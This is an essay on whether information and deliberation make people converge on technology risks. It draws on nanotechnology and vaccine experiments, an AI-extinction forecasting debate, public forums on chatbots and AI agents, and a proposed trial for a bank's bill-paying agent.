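The best-known evidence against the hope that informed people will come to agree on risks is about nanotechnology, the making of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, surveyed 1,862 Americans, about 81% of whom had heard little or nothing about it. Roughly 1,500 participants read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one about possible dangers, such as harm from breathing the materials in. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a 4-point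 scale, with higher scores for greater benefits relative to risks.

| Worldview | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information hardly changed the overall average, but it made hierarchical individualists more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less favourable, as the theory of cultural cognition predicts. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the information, but 0.24 points less favourable with it.

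Kahan presented the result much more dramatically in a later chapter. Using a statistical model, he estimated that 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians would see a net benefit without information. With information, 86% of hierarchical individualists would, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians. The raw averages moved by only 0.16 points, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make a shift in the predicted direction more likely to count as significant.

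Also, most of these people were forming an opinion for the first time rather than changing their minds. Nobody checked what they had learned from the two paragraphs.

The experiment did undermine the popular hope that knowing more about a technology reassures people. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology saw a net benefit, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. Individualists were more likely to have read about nanotechnology in the first place. Similarly, if a poll shows that people who know more about AI fear it less, or more, their knowledge may not be the reason.

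### Whether evidence backfires

In three large experiments, Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, did not find that challenging people's views makes them hold those views more strongly, although some researchers had concluded that it often does. In one experiment, they surveyed 2,122 Americans within two weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs of evidence for gun control, some saw graphs of evidence against it, and some saw neither. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of gun control shifted their views against the evidence they saw, although a few individuals may have done so. Coppock (2016) found no such shift in any subgroup across 20 experiments, and most of the changes in opinion lasted at least 10 days.

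People might be more stubborn about the issues they care about most. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked people about those issues and had a language model write arguments against each person's position. Opinions hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

These findings are compatible with the nanotechnology result. Suppose the paragraph on benefits would make a fully trusting reader 1 point more favourable, and the paragraph on dangers would make that reader 1 point less favourable. An individualist who gives the dangers half as much credit ends up 0.5 points more favourable, while a communitarian who gives the benefits half as much credit ends up 0.5 points less favourable. Each paragraph moved both readers in the direction it supported, but their views are now 1 point further apart.

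Balanced information is fairer than one-sided evidence, but it may not lead people to agree, because it gives them more to choose from. One-sided evidence tends to move readers in the same direction.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, gave people far more time than it takes to read two paragraphs. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, and the worried group were experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

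The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups had learned enough to summarise the other side's arguments well. But three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk, which was news from outside the project.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might bring their views closer. Learning the answer to one of their best questions would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

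It would be natural to conclude that they disagreed about values. The podcast debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed suggest otherwise. For pairs of speakers on opposite sides, they identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others:

| What the root disagreement was about | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
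| Causes and effects | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Most of the rest were about definitions. Values account for a ninth of the disagreement about extinction, compared with a third for relationships, though the figure for relationships comes from a small number of conversations.

People who disagree mainly about facts can therefore still disagree after 80 hours of work, because nobody yet has the facts that would settle the matter. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. No briefing written in 2023 could show which starting point would better predict what happens by 2100.

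The two sides were closer on what to do. Some sceptics regarded even a 1% risk as high, and one thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of disaster as to a 25% chance. Such sceptics could support the same precautions as the worried group without agreeing on a probability.

### Chatbots in four countries

Members of the public may change their minds more easily than people who have spent years on a subject. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a weekend of structured discussion about how chatbots should behave. 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). They talked in small groups by video and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of another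 1,108 people only filled in the surveys.

| Thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Opinion became more favourable in every country, but the countries did not converge. Brazil and the United States were 27.8 points apart before the weekend and 27.3 points apart after it. There was little opportunity for convergence, because participants deliberated only with people from their own country, in their own language.

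Opinions converged more within each country, where people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved towards each other. Participants may also have learned some facts. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, but by less than 4 in Brazil and Germany.

The forum shows little about whether people accept decisions they dislike. Participants rated the event at least 8 out of 10, but people can enjoy a discussion and still resent its outcome, and this forum's outcome was not binding. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the public's views as adding to those of experts and other stakeholders.

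Only a third of the people first interviewed were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited attended. The researchers weighted the results to match each country's population by characteristics such as age, gender and education. They could not as easily correct for the possibility that people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots are more open to persuasion than others.

### Finding agreement that already exists

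Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed rules on a website and voted on one another's proposals. Most proposals that got through had broad support, although the software identified two groups of voters with different opinions. Anthropic then trained a model on rules that both groups supported.

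Voters in this exercise didn't have to learn anything or talk to anyone, though the exercise is sometimes mentioned alongside deliberation. It identified rules people already agreed on and left out the rest. For instance, voters split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the final list did not settle that question. The method is an easy way to find an overlapping consensus, but it does not help resolve the remaining disputes.

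Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI system designed to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members criticised the leading one, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards.

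That is real convergence, but it doesn't show that anybody became better informed. The machine did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could produce a well-written statement of it. People can also endorse a statement because it is tactful, then disagree again when somebody has to spend money to act on it.

### More countries and more companies

Later forums were about AI agents rather than chatbots. According to *Community Forums*, a list of Meta's events, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in one in October 2024. In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, for 503 people in India and the United States.

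Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in 2025 favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medicine or money. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing.

The answer about approval is more useful to a developer than a yes or no, because it gives a condition that might satisfy both sides. Still, agreement at the end of a forum is evidence of convergence only if people disagreed at the start. A stronger test of agreement across borders would be to put Indians and Americans in the same small groups and ask them for one joint recommendation.

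Other recent work has dealt more directly with practical decisions. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a deliberation on what "politically unbiased" AI would mean. The organisers doubted that experts could write a definition that all sides would accept in such a polarised country.

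### Information that people can use

Readers of the nanotechnology paragraphs learned that some materials "may be harmful", but not which ones, how often or to whom. They had to guess the rest from their general attitude to technology, so it's not surprising that their guesses differed.

Concrete information leaves people with less to guess. Suppose a bank wants its AI agent to pay customers' bills. Telling people that "agents can make mistakes" is nearly useless. It would be better to tell them that in a test of 10,000 payments, the agent sent 12 to the wrong account, the bank recovered the money in 9 cases, and the other 3 customers lost $200 each. Some evidence suggests that specific information can change even very stubborn beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* discusses experiments in which an AI answered the particular reasons each person gave for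 believing a conspiracy theory, and many of them became less convinced, with lasting effect.

The briefing should also state how uncertain the figures are. With 12 errors in 10,000 payments, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6 to 21 per 10,000. And it should tell customers if the test used only printed bills, because the agent might do worse with handwritten ones. Leaving out these limits makes the briefing more persuasive at first, but people who discover the omission later will have good reason to distrust the rest.

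People may distrust information from the start because of who it comes from. Kahan describes an experiment in which people judged whether a book's author was a trustworthy expert. The author had the same excellent qualifications in every version, but people were much more likely to say yes when his conclusion suited their worldview.

Another experiment suggests a remedy. Kahan and colleagues asked 1,500 Americans about a vaccine that protects girls from a virus that causes cervical cancer. One group got no information, and the other two read arguments for and against the vaccine. People with opposing worldviews disagreed more when they read the arguments without named authors than when they got no information. The gap was wider still when each side heard its favoured argument from an expert who seemed to share its values and the opposing argument from one who didn't. It was smaller when the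 experts swapped sides, and also when the experts' values gave neither side a reason to see the issue as a contest between cultures. For the bank's agent, the remedy would be to find a consumer advocate who sincerely supports it and a technology investor who sincerely opposes it.

It also helps to separate facts from recommendations. In a third experiment, people read versions of a news story that reported the same scientific findings on climate change. In one version the scientists recommended stricter pollution rules, and in the other they recommended more nuclear power. Individualists and hierarchists were more likely to believe the findings in the nuclear version. A bank that writes "the agent makes few mistakes, so customers should not have to approve payments" encourages people who want to keep control of their money to doubt the error rate. It would do better to give the error rate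 first and let people discuss approval afterwards.

### Who writes the briefing

Informed people may have received very different information. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers surveyed the audience of a book talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard before and after the event. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and the estimates of people who knew least about the subject tended to change most. But after Meta's forum, people viewed AI more favorably.

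The two results are compatible, since somebody can like chatbots and fear what comes after them. But the organisers chose the questions that each audience discussed. The two guiding questions listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, and neither covered whether companies should sell agents yet.

Outside reviewers can catch slanted material, and both Stanford forums used them. The 2025 reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and academics from India. Reviewers are less useful if they can correct only the answers to questions that other people chose. It would be fairer to let critics of the technology add questions and write part of the briefing, and to publish all of it so that outsiders could see what was missing.

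Even a fair process may produce agreement that doesn't last. A survey taken at the end of a good weekend of discussion partly reflects people's experience of the weekend, so organisers could question them again six months later, after they have gone back to their usual friends and news. Some agreements should also expire when the technology changes, because an agreement made in 2023 about programs that could only hold conversations doesn't cover programs that spend money. A panel might reasonably reach a different conclusion if the facts change.

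### A trial that separates facts from values

Suppose 300 people have deliberated about the bank's agent, but before the bank has tested it. They still disagree about whether it should pay bills without asking. The earlier design for roadside screens gave people figures and then observed their choices. Here researchers could learn more by making people commit themselves before anyone knows the figures:

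1. Everybody predicts how many of 10,000 payments will go wrong, and votes on whether to allow the agent.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, also write down the largest number of errors they would accept.
3. The bank runs a trial with volunteers, refunds every loss, and lets independent auditors count the errors.
4. Everybody sees the result and votes again. The other half now write down their limits for the first time.

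Imagine that the auditors count 12 errors, and consider three people from the half who set limits in advance:

| | Errors expected | Errors accepted | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 20 | Allow | Allow |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | Refuse | Allow |
| Chloe | 50 | 8 | Refuse | Refuse |

Ben and Chloe voted the same way in the first vote, but Ben disagreed with Ana only about the facts. Chloe also cares more about each error, so better information won't change her mind. The bank would have to make the agent more accurate, let her switch it off, or persuade her that the decision was fair even though it went against her.

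The random split tests whether people adjust their values to protect a conclusion. If the agent's opponents who set their limits after seeing the result choose much lower limits than opponents who set them beforehand, some of them are probably adjusting their limits to protect their conclusion. The same is true if supporters who saw the result first choose much higher limits. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they believed the auditors, since a person who thinks the bank hid 40 errors may have the same values as Ben.

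Nobody can run such a trial for human extinction. Researchers could still ask people what probability of catastrophe would make them stop a project, and compare the answers with their forecasts. A sceptic who expects a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and a worried expert who expects 20% might both say they would stop at 1%. They would then disagree about the project only because their forecasts differ. If they both said 0.1%, they would agree to stop it despite their different forecasts.
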